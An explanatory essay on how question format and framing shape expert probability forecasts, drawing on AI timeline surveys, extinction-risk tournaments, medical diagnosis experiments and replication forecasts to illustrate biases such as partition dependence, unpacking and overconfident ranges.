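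Some of the gap in years depends on how the answers were analysed. Each researcher supplied only three points, so Grace and her co-authors fitted a smooth curve to them, of a kind that always reaches 100% eventually. In 2016 the typical researcher who gave probabilities put the chance at only 30% by the last year on the form. Any 50% date for that person is an extrapolation, and the curve gives a date even for someone who suspects that the event will never happen. The medians in the first of these two tables need no fitted curve, so they are stronger evidence that the effect is real.

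The format can also affect whether experts seem to have changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues recontacted some of the 2016 respondents three years later and matched 49 of them to their old answers. The 22 who gave probabilities for fixed years lowered their median chance for 40 years ahead from 22% to 10%. The 27 who named years moved, if anything, in the other direction, and their median wait for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40. Only the first change was statistically significant, and both groups were very small. But a researcher who had asked only about fixed years might have reported that AI experts were becoming more sceptical.

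### Why the answers differ

AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same effect among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, so it isn't limited to AI experts. Nobody seems to have established the cause.

Perhaps most people have only a vague idea of how the probability rises over time, and lean towards small numbers. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of an event happening within 40 years could reasonably be anything from 30% to 50%. If asked when the chance will reach 50%, she can defend 40 years or longer, and says 40. If asked for the chance within 40 years, she can defend 30% or more, and says 30%. She chooses a low number both times, but her first answer implies that the event will come sooner than her second does. These answers would match the 2016 medians exactly.

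If this is right, the gap should reverse when people estimate the chance that the event will *not* have happened by a given year, because a low answer to that question implies an early date. The AI surveys didn't include such a question, but it would be easy to add.

Some respondents also misread the format. In the 2023 survey, 196 people (about 7%) gave at least one set of answers in which the probability that something had happened fell as time passed. Seven of them gave probabilities for the three dates that added up to 100%, so they had apparently split the future into three periods and divided the probability among them. Grace and her co-authors removed these answers. Other people may have made the same mistake undetected, because answers such as 10%, 30% and 60% also add up to 100% but rise over time as they should. Their probabilities for the later dates would have been too low.

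### Which format is more accurate?

The decision analysts Ali Abbas and David Budescu, with two colleagues, compared the two formats in a general experiment in 2008 (*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*). In one method, participants saw a fixed probability as a segment of a wheel and looked for the value of an uncertain quantity that matched it. In the other, they judged the probability of a fixed value. The second method, which corresponds to a fixed-year question, did slightly but consistently better. Its answers were more accurate and broke the rule of the rising curve less often. Participants were a little faster with it, and most preferred it.

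Asking for probabilities has a slight advantage on ordinary quantities, but that is only a weak reason to prefer it here. It can't show whether 17 years or 34 years was the better estimate for machines that can do everything. Grace and her co-authors wrote in both 2017 and 2024 that they didn't know which format was more accurate, so they combined the two.

Finding out which format is more accurate would require many resolved questions about technologies that arrived early and late. Forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too late, so a test on AI alone would probably favor the format that produces earlier dates. The same format would probably have done worse on carbon capture, where experts expected far too much. Zhang and colleagues hoped to score their respondents' milestones eventually, but by January 2022 only two of the 2016 milestones had clearly been reached.

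For now, it is safest to compare dates only with dates and probabilities only with probabilities. Most mistakes come from comparing one survey's median year with another's median percentage and treating the difference as a disagreement between experts.

### Percentages and odds for very small chances

The choice between percentages and odds hardly matters for a chance near one half, but it can matter enormously for very small chances. The best-known case comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which also collected forecasts of human extinction in its 2022 tournament. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%, with both groups answering in percentages.

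The institute also surveyed college graduates from the general public. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, respondents first read ten examples of known chances, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then estimated the chances by filling in the X in "1 in X".

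| Event by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X", after reading examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The two surveys differed in both the answer format and the examples, so the result doesn't show that odds alone lower people's estimates. The examples may account for most of the difference. Someone who has just read about lightning and presidents has been reminded that chances can be tiny, and may also think the researchers want a number in the millions. Readers of the institute's announcement argued over this, and one proposed a way to separate the two effects. Some people would answer in percentages after reading about rare events, with lightning written as 0.0003%, while others would answer in odds after reading only about common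 events, such as a die landing on five.

Percentages probably push estimates in the other direction. Someone who only wants to say "very unlikely" may answer 1%, because it is the lowest whole percentage above zero. But 1% is a high probability for a catastrophe, since an airline with 100 flights a day would average one crash a day if each flight had a 1% chance of crashing.

Neither median is easy to believe. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which implies a chance of about 1 in 13,000 of dying out in any 78-year period. The public's median answer is over 600 times higher than that when given as a percentage and over 1,000 times lower when given as odds. Humans are far more numerous and widespread than most mammals, and no other species has built nuclear weapons, so a thoughtful person could estimate a risk well above or below this base rate. But similar groups of people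 are much less likely to have had good reasons for both answers.

### Would experts show the same effect?

Nobody has published a comparison of these formats for experts' estimates of extinction risk. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, expected the format to affect experts less because most of them already had considered views. Superforecasters should also be more used to converting between percentages and odds. This is plausible, but another reader replied that with a gap of six orders of magnitude, the effect on experts could be much smaller and still be large. If the format changed experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their 6% would become 1 in 17,000.

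The superforecasters' other answers are somewhat reassuring, because the group was clearly willing to go below 1% on a percentage scale and seems to have distinguished between small numbers. Their median estimates of the chance of extinction were 0.01% (1 in 10,000) for an engineered pathogen, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.38% for AI. These estimates are still thousands of times higher than the figure the public gave in odds, and we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the forecasters and how much from the format.

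Grace and her co-authors give another reason to expect a smaller effect among AI researchers. In 2023, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave extinction or a similar disaster a median chance of 9%, while those who had thought little about it gave 5%. They suggest that if more thought leads to higher estimates, a few more examples of rare events are unlikely to lower them drastically. The argument is weak because, as they acknowledge in the survey's appendix, people who worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it. Thinking longer about a risk is also quite different from thinking about it on another scale.

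Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains." The tournament's figures could be too high or too low, and the institute has been working on better methods.

Waiting for outcomes would not help much in judging which of two low forecasts is more accurate. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and a forecast of 1 in 30 million gets practically zero. Both scores are nearly perfect, even though the first forecaster might spend billions on prevention and the second might spend nothing. A researcher could tell the two apart by having them forecast many unlikely events that resolve soon. If 150 independent events each had a 2% chance, at least one would happen 95% of the time, so seeing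 none would be strong evidence against the 2% forecasts. The same test for forecasts of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 events.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Experts can also answer with a range, for example by giving two dates between which they are 90% sure that a technique will first succeed. This is still a fixed-probability question, since the two dates are usually those by which the expert thinks success is 5% and 95% likely.

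It is also the format in which overconfidence is worst. The 90% ranges that Clemen and Lichtendahl described contained the true value only 40% to 60% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve and the ranges are centred in the right place, they would have to be two to three times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. The psychologists Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman reached a similar conclusion in 2004 from their own experiments, where people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been.

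In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, to predict four numbers describing the impact of COVID-19 by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). For each number, the experts gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. Well-calibrated ranges would have contained the answer for three of the four numbers on average, but the experts' ranges contained it for 1.8.

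About 2,000 members of the public did worse than the experts, even when the researchers counted only those who were good with numbers. The experts' ranges were therefore useful, but they missed the true answer more than half the time. Most of the misses probably came from a single mistake, which was to underestimate the size of the pandemic as a whole. Doubling the width of every range would have captured more of the answers, but moving the ranges upwards might have captured them with less widening.

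The questioner can also supply a range and ask how likely it is to contain the answer, instead of asking the expert to produce a 75% range. Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin tried this in 2004 and found that overconfidence almost disappeared. Their result fits with the small advantage that Abbas and Budescu found for fixed values. In both experiments, people did better when they judged the probability of a given value than when they produced a value for a given probability.

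The method for combining several experts' ranges also matters. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a technique will first succeed in 5 to 10 years, and another is 90% sure that it will take 20 to 30. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 12.5 to 20 years, a period that both experts consider unlikely. Averaging their probabilities for each year gives a range of about 5 to 30 years, which reflects their disagreement. McAndrew and colleagues used the second method, which may partly explain why their ranges for vaccine approval dates did so much better than their medians.

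Experts sometimes give a range around a probability, such as "a 20% to 40% chance" that a treatment will work. The range can show how unsure an expert feels, but nobody can find out whether it was too narrow, because the treatment will either work or fail, and neither result falls inside or outside the range.

### Rounding, and what people mean by 50%

Experts round nearly all their estimates, as the clinical investigators did with their multiples of five. In the middle of the scale, rounding to the nearest 5% matters little, because it moves an estimate by at most 2.5 points and adds only about 0.0006 to a calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score. Near zero, it can change the meaning completely. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.2% has to answer either 0%, which rules the outcome out, or 5%, which is 25 times what they believe.

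Rounding forecasts more coarsely loses information. In 2018 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and his colleagues took 888,328 forecasts of world events and rounded them to a few broad levels, like the verbal categories that intelligence agencies use. The rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and extreme forecasts accounted for only part of the loss. Those forecasters answered many questions and could learn from the results, so small differences between their numbers carried information. But an expert who says 37% about a wholly untested technique doesn't necessarily know more than one who says 40%.

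Experts round dates too, and they round more coarsely when the date is further away. In the 2016 survey, the median answers for when machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do AI research were 25, 50 and 100 years. Few people who think 50 years is slightly too short will answer 57. They may well jump to 75 or 100, so a slight change of opinion can move the answer by decades.

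The most troublesome round number is 50%. When a question about probability is open-ended, an unusually large share of people often give exactly this answer. Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues concluded in 2000 that many of them say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea, rather than that the event is as likely to happen as not. Someone who knows nothing about a new cancer drug should probably give its chance of success as much less than 50%, because most new cancer drugs fail.

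A fixed-probability question avoids this problem, since the questioner supplies the 50%. With a fixed-year question or a simple request for a percentage, the questioner can ask people who answer 50% what they meant. In the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, people who answer 50% to some questions are then asked whether they think the two outcomes are about equally likely or are just unsure about the chances. Many say they are unsure.

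Without such a follow-up, experts who answer 50% because they have no idea can determine a survey's median. If 100 experts estimate the chance that a new technique will work, and 45 say 10%, 15 say 80%, and 40 say 50% because they have no idea, the median is 50%. Among the 60 experts with an opinion, none of whom said 50%, the median is 10%.

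## Does it matter how an outcome is described or divided?

Experts' estimates also depend on how detailed the description of an outcome is and on how the questioner divides the possibilities. In one experiment, junior doctors gave a 50% chance that a patient's abdominal pain had a cause other than the two on their list. Other doctors, whose list named three more causes, gave all causes other than the original two a total of 69%.

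### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed the best-known explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They think that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The probability of A rather than B is A's share of their combined support:

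P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

"Death from an accident" describes the same event as "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident". People usually judge the event more probable when they read the longer description, because it reminds them of causes they had overlooked and makes the others more prominent. Psychologists call this kind of listing unpacking. Unpacking the alternative to an outcome lowers the outcome's judged probability.

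Suppose an expert estimates the chance that surgeons will be able to repair a severed spinal cord within 20 years. If success has a support of 2 and failure a support of 6, she says 2/(2+6), or 25%. If the questioner mentions stem cells, implants and gene therapy as possible routes, and this doubles the support for success, she says 4/(4+6), or 40%. If the questioner instead mentions several obstacles, and this raises the support for failure to 10, she says 2/(2+10), or 17%. In either case, she has learned nothing about spinal cords unless one of the routes or obstacles was new to her.

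### Diagnoses and prognoses

*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on 59 junior doctors at Stanford University. The researchers described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen and said that she had only one condition. Half the doctors estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half were given a list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

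| Cause of the pain | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Ectopic pregnancy (the remainder) | 19% | 15% |
| Everything else | 50% | 69% |

The doctors knew that their probabilities had to add up to 100%, so the 19 extra points for other causes had to come from the other diagnoses. Most came from gastroenteritis, whose probability fell by half when the question named three illnesses that any doctor would know about.

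In another experiment, 52 experienced physicians at Tel Aviv University read about a 67-year-old man who had been admitted with a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. These averages add up to 164%, but they should total about 100% because exactly one of the four outcomes must happen.

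The formula can reproduce this total. Suppose each of the four outcomes has a support of 1 when named. When one is judged, the other three would have a combined support of 3 if they were also named. If their support is only 1.44 when they are grouped as "anything else", each named outcome gets a probability of 1/(1 + 1.44), or 41%, and the four probabilities add up to 164%. Grouping the other three would then have cut their support by about half.

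To test whether people simply overestimate whatever they are asked about, Redelmeier and colleagues described the same patient to 149 medical students. Half judged the probability that he would survive his stay in hospital, and the others judged the probability that he would die there. The average answers were 78% and 21%, a total of 99% rather than well over 100%. Support theory predicts a total of about 100% when there are only two possibilities, because neither is a vague remainder. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% for pairs of opposites, and extended the theory to allow for them.

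Answers that total 100% can still be inaccurate. The physicians' 14% for dying in hospital was higher than the rate in the medical literature, so the students' 21% was probably further off.

Changing the description can also affect treatment. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache who took steroids for lupus. When the text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it mentioned sinusitis and four more serious conditions, 32% did, although her symptoms were the same.

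Some of this may be sensible, since a student could reasonably take the list as a hint that the patient's doctors were worried about those conditions. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that hints may contribute but don't think they explain everything. The physicians in Tel Aviv knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes, so they had no reason to think the one they were given was special.

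### Causes missing from a list

People who judge a technique often work from a list of ways it could fail. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe their experiment, published in 1978, on whether people notice when such a list is incomplete. They used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, to show why a car might not start. The tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems.

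College students estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch of a diagram. Some saw a version that left out the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief, so they should have added those failures to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the experiment with professional mechanics.

| | "All other" on the full diagram | Correct "all other" on the shortened diagram | Actual answer on the shortened diagram |
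|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Mechanics | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The correct figures here are only the ones that would be consistent with the first column. Nobody checked why cars fail to start, so the experiment can't show which diagram led to better estimates.

Experience seems to have helped the mechanics allow for the missing branches. They had about 15 years of experience on average and moved 41% of the missing failures to "all other problems", while the students moved only 16%. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems harsh given this difference. The size of the mechanics' advantage is uncertain, however, because there were only 13 of them on one diagram and 16 on the other.

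In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. Nobody has a full diagram of the ways an untested technique could fail, so an expert who lists four known obstacles and then adds a few per cent for "unforeseen problems" may be underestimating what the list leaves out, as the students did.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three of the possible reasons for the mistake. People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important.

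### Drifting towards equal shares

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen add another reason. They suggest that people start by giving every category on the list an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The answers therefore depend on how the questioner divides the possibilities, an effect Fox and Clemen call partition dependence. They found it in five studies. People who knew more about the subject showed less of it, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some.

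Knowledge may offer less protection when the outcome is untested, because experts know less about it than about the rest of their field.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* expresses the idea as a weighted average. For a list of *n* categories, and a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the model is roughly:

stated probability = *w* × (what the person believes) + (1 − *w*) × (1/*n*)

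Suppose an expert believes that a technique has a 10% chance of succeeding by the end of 2030, and that *w* is 0.7. (Both numbers are invented.) The table shows the answers she would give on three different forms. For the last form, it shows the sum of her answers for the four separate years.

| Categories on the form | Equal share for success by 2030 | Her stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030; later or never | 50% | 22% |
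| By 2030; 2031–2040; 2041–2060; later or never | 25% | 14.5% |
| 2027; 2028; 2029; 2030; later or never | 80% | 31% |

Someone who wanted experts to sound excited about the technique could choose the last form without writing a single biased word.

The model also suggests a partial remedy, which is to use the differences between an expert's answers. Suppose she believes that the chance is 10% by 2030, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2060. If each date gets its own yes-or-no question, she will answer 22%, 36% and 57%. Each answer includes the same 15 points of drift, which cancel when one answer is subtracted from another. The differences are 14 points for the 2030s and 21 points for the following two decades. Both are smaller than the 20% and 30% she believes, but they are in the same ratio, 2 to 3. *Interior Additivity* proposes a method for decision analysts based on this property.

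Even without a printed list, people can divide up the possibilities in their heads. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of an early study of the effect, discusses the chance that next Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. Someone who thinks "either it will or it won't" starts from 1/2, while someone who compares the seven days starts from 1/7. The question "Will this technique work?" encourages the first way of thinking, which may be one reason so many people with no idea of the answer say 50%.

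Asking for a range doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, the lower and upper probabilities that untrained people give also depend on how the possible outcomes are divided into categories.

### Every task or every occupation

AI researchers expect machines to be able to do all human work much sooner when the question is about every task than when it is about every occupation. Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey received 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations.

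| What machines could do better and more cheaply than people | 10% chance (2023 survey) | 50% chance (2023 survey) | 50% chance (2022 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

These dates are inconsistent if an occupation is made up of tasks. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the date for occupations can't be later. Grace and colleagues say that the relationship between the two is debatable. Workers do have to coordinate the separate tasks in a job, but coordinating them is also a task. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both are about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

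The 69-year gap is imprecise because half of the researchers gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually no more than 50 years away, so a date like 2116 depends heavily on the curve fitted to their answers. The direction of the gap is much more certain, since it also appears in the 2016 medians, which need no fitted curve. Researchers who named years put a 50% chance for every task 40 years away, but even a 10% chance for every occupation 50 years away.

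Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they mention several differences between the questions. Only the researchers who were asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Despite the instructions, some of the others may have thought that automating an occupation meant employers actually replacing the workers. Some researchers may also have considered physical work only if they were asked about occupations.

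The occupation question also came after a series of others. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Then they named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced very quickly. I think the order of the questions is a promising explanation. Support theory predicts that naming a job that will be hard to automate makes full automation seem less likely, because it unpacks the ways in which full automation could fail to happen. It would be easy to test this by having some researchers name the hardest task before they answer the question about tasks.

 

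Until someone does, the survey can be cited for two very different dates. The later one also seems less stable, since it moved by 48 years between 2022 and 2023 while the date for tasks moved by 13.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The expert panel LEAP's first survey, in 2025, described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and gave respondents no "none of these" option. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it could write Pulitzer-worthy novels and develop new cures for cancer on its own.

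A critic objected in November 2025 that people who expected less than the slow scenario had no way to say so, and that it was strange to present such large advances as the minimum. One of the survey's authors replied that "slow" also covered anything slower, since respondents only had to consider which scenario would fit best. The author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, and that a longer list would have made the survey more tiring.

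The reply is reasonable, but partition dependence partly supports the objection. An equal split gives each scenario 33% when there are three and 25% when there are four. Adding a fourth scenario with hardly any progress would therefore probably have lowered the figure for rapid progress, even among people who thought the new scenario unlikely. The lack of such a scenario matters less now than it did in 2025. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but in 2026 an AI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem and another helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

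A separate objection concerned what the answers meant. The panellists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030, not how likely the scenario was. The average predictions were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported these as the probabilities of the scenarios.

A candidate whom everyone expects to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win, so an expected share of the vote shouldn't be read as a probability of winning. For the panel, suppose that 70% of the members will choose the scenario that fits best, whichever it is, and that the other 30% will split evenly between the other two. Someone who gives rapid progress a 15% chance should then predict that it will get 0.15 × 70% + 0.85 × 15%, or about 23% of the votes. The institute reported that same figure, but the probability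 behind it in this example is about a third lower.

It was also unclear how forecasters should answer if they expected the panel to be unanimous but didn't know which way it would go. A forecaster might see a 51% chance of progress so fast that everyone on the panel would choose "rapid", and a 49% chance that nobody would. The average share choosing "rapid" would then be 51%, but the most likely share would be 100%.

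The institute accepted this criticism. By early December 2025 it had changed its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

### Outcomes that need several steps

Many untested outcomes require several things to go right, and the obvious way to estimate the overall chance is to multiply the chances of the steps. McKenzie, a co-author of separate surveys of neuroscientists and physicians on brain preservation, has listed six conditions for preservation to succeed for a particular person:

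1. The procedure, carried out under ideal conditions, keeps the information behind memory and personality.
2. This person's preservation is close enough to the ideal. (Someone who dies alone may not be found for days.)
3. The brain stays preserved for as long as necessary.
4. Civilisation survives for long enough.
5. Someone develops the technology for revival.
6. Someone uses it to revive this person.

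McKenzie warns against estimating these separately and multiplying them, because most of them depend on the first. If the procedure keeps the information, evidence for it should accumulate over the years. Preservation organisations would then grow and become more professional, and more people would want to develop revival technology. If the procedure doesn't work, researchers would probably discover that, and the field would shrink.

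The effect on the total can be very large. Suppose the first of six conditions has a 40% chance of holding. If it holds, each of the other five has an independent 90% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 30% chance. The chance that all six hold is 0.4 × 0.9⁵, or about 24%.

An expert who considers each of the later conditions on its own will correctly estimate its probability as 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30%, which is 54%. If she then multiplies 40% by 54% five times, she gets about 2%, which is a thirteenth of the correct figure even though all six of her estimates are right.

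However, the five conditions probably do not all depend so strongly on the first. The survival of civilisation has very little to do with whether a chemical preserves synapses, and a person can die alone however good the procedure is. In the next table, each later condition still has an overall chance of 54%, but some are independent of the first.

| Later conditions that depend on the first | Chance that all six hold |
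|---|---|
| All five | 24% |
| All except the survival of civilisation | 14% |
| All except the survival of civilisation and the quality of this person's preservation | 9% |
| None | 2% |

McKenzie works for a non-profit organisation that preserves brains, so he has an interest in the higher figures, but his point about multiplication is correct. The practical solution is to make each question conditional on the success of the earlier steps, such as "If the procedure keeps the information, how likely is the brain to stay preserved?" Multiplying the answers is then valid, provided that the experts really do assume the earlier steps have succeeded.

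Even then, a long list of steps can make the total too low. If people drift towards 50% on every yes-or-no question, the drift accumulates. Someone who believes that each of six steps has a 90% chance should arrive at 53%. With the same drift as in the earlier example, she would say 78% for each step and arrive at 23%. (If she thought every step unlikely, the drift would make her total too high instead.)

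A list of steps may also describe only one route to the outcome. Revival might be possible by simulating the brain on a computer or by repairing it molecule by molecule. If each route had an independent 30% chance of becoming available, the chance of at least one would be 51%, but an estimate based on only one route would be 30%.

### Persuasive stories

A detailed story can have the opposite effect and make an outcome that needs several steps seem too likely. In 1982 Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The typical estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%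 for the invasion and suspension together.

The invasion and the suspension together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future with both events also contains the suspension. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the two countries to break off relations, which they may have struggled to think of without it.

Doctors make this mistake with illnesses too. Tversky and Kahneman asked about a hundred physicians to rank several symptoms by how likely a woman with a blood clot in her lung was to have them. Most ranked the combination of breathlessness and partial paralysis above partial paralysis alone. Breathlessness is typical of such a clot and paralysis isn't, so adding breathlessness made the description seem more plausible even though it became less probable.

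Forecasts of new technology are often told as stories, and added detail can make a story seem more likely. People may think "an AI system maps a preserved patient's synapses, and in 2150 a hospital uses the map to revive her" is more likely than "a hospital revives a preserved patient in 2150", although the first can't happen without the second.

A researcher can detect this error by asking for the probability of the whole outcome and of each part. In the invented brain-preservation example, the chance that all six conditions hold can't exceed the 40% chance of the first. Someone who gave all six a 50% chance would have to lower that estimate or raise the 40%. The check can't detect smaller errors, though, because the six overall rates alone are compatible with any total from 0% to 40%.

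## How does the evidence put before experts change their estimates?

Experts change their estimates when new evidence arrives, but one striking result can move people more than a large body of unremarkable results that supports the conclusion equally well. The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky published the best-known demonstration of this in 1992. They distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme the result is, from its weight, meaning how much evidence there is and how reliable it is.

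Their simplest experiment was about spinning coins, which, unlike tossed coins, tend to favour one side. Participants imagined a coin that lands on its favoured side three times in five, without knowing which side that was. They then saw the results of some spins, such as five heads out of five, and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads. Every head multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between heads and tails matters:

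odds that the coin favours heads = 1.5^(heads − tails)

Five heads and no tails give the same odds as 11 heads and six tails, 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88%. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) includes an early draft of the study with the median answers of 16 Stanford students.

| Heads | Tails | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 88% | 77% |
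| 11 | 6 | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 | 14 | 88% | 60% |
| 3 | 0 | 77% | 85% |
| 10 | 7 | 77% | 59.5% |

The students read slightly too much into short, one-sided runs and far too little into long, mixed ones.

A new technique with one impressive result resembles the coin that landed heads five times out of five. Suppose a treatment helps either 60% or 40% of patients, and the two rates are equally likely. If it helps all of the first five patients, there is an 88% chance that the true rate is 60%. The chance is the same if it helps 11 of the first 17. Experts who think like the students would estimate 92.5% after the first result and 64.5% after the second.

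Most new techniques fail, so estimates should usually start well below 50%. People also make too little allowance for this. In another of the experiments, students learned that a type of coin had a 10% chance of favouring heads, and then saw eight heads in ten spins. Their median estimate of the probability that the coin favoured heads was 80%, but the correct answer was 55%.

The coin problem also leaves out selective publicity. If 20 laboratories each try a useless treatment on five patients, and half of such patients recover anyway, there is a 47% chance that at least one laboratory will see all five recover. Outsiders will probably hear about that laboratory and not the others.

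Later experiments support the idea that people give too much importance to the strength of evidence relative to its weight, but they cast doubt on the finding of overconfidence. In *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations* (2015), Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues had 111 people watch rolls of real dice and bet money on which of two cups the dice had come from, then inferred each person's probability estimates from the bets. Griffin and Tversky's participants gave estimates that differed by an average of 20.6 points between the most and least striking samples that supported the same conclusion equally well, while the bettors' estimates differed by 6.1 points.

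The bettors also seemed too cautious. After five matching dice out of five, their bets implied a probability of 70% instead of the correct 88%. However, the 70% includes an adjustment for people's dislike of risk. Without the adjustment it would be 93%, almost the same as the students' answer.

*Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, a review of many such experiments, concludes that people usually infer too little from evidence, especially from large samples. In one experiment, people judged which of two decks a sample of cards came from. The correct probability was 80% after six cards and 99.9999% after 60 cards in the same proportions, but the median answers were 68% and 70%. With samples of three or five, people in the reviewed experiments were about right on average.

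An expert who has seen one impressive result will probably give it more weight than a large, dull study that supports the technique equally well. This does not necessarily make her overconfident, but she will be if she also forgets how rarely new techniques work, or that she heard about the result because it was impressive.

### More information and more confidence

More information can also make experts surer without making them much more accurate. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight practising clinical psychologists, a young man's case history in four instalments. After each one they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him. Between the first instalment and the last, their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, and their accuracy from 26% to 28%. Guessing would have given an accuracy of 20%.

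Oskamp used a single case, and the file may not have contained the answers. But Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, also found that extra information raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. They suggest that people don't account for their limited ability to use the extra information. Someone predicting a football match can combine a few statistics in her head but probably not 30, yet she may feel better informed with 30.

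More information can reduce overconfidence when people give ranges for unknown quantities instead of probabilities, because they make better predictions and also widen their ranges. Still, when a survey sends experts a long dossier on a new technique, researchers can't assume that the experts' greater confidence afterwards reflects greater knowledge.

### Will a published result hold up?

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat some prominent mouse experiments of the kind that often provide the first evidence for a new cancer drug. For *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman asked 138 experts and 58 novices (trainees in molecular biology) to forecast the results of the first six replications before they were known. Results for five were available when the paper was published.

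| What the repeat experiment would show | Average forecast | Times it happened | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statistically significant effect | 75% | 0 of 5 | 0.55 |
| An effect as large as the original | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0.26 |

With an independent 75% chance of a significant effect in each experiment, all five would have failed only about one time in a thousand. The project's later results were better, and by its end in 2021, about 40% of the positive effects it re-examined had held up on most of its criteria. At that rate, five failures in a row would happen about one time in 13, so the first batch was probably unlucky, but 75% was still much too high.

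Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the researchers believed in the original effects but doubted their size. The 50% forecasts are weak evidence of that doubt, because an expert who fully trusted the published size should also have said 50%. Even if the original experiment was unbiased, chance would make a perfect repeat find a smaller effect about half the time. Published effects tend to be exaggerated, because small studies reach statistical significance most easily when chance makes an effect look large, so the right forecast was probably below 50%.

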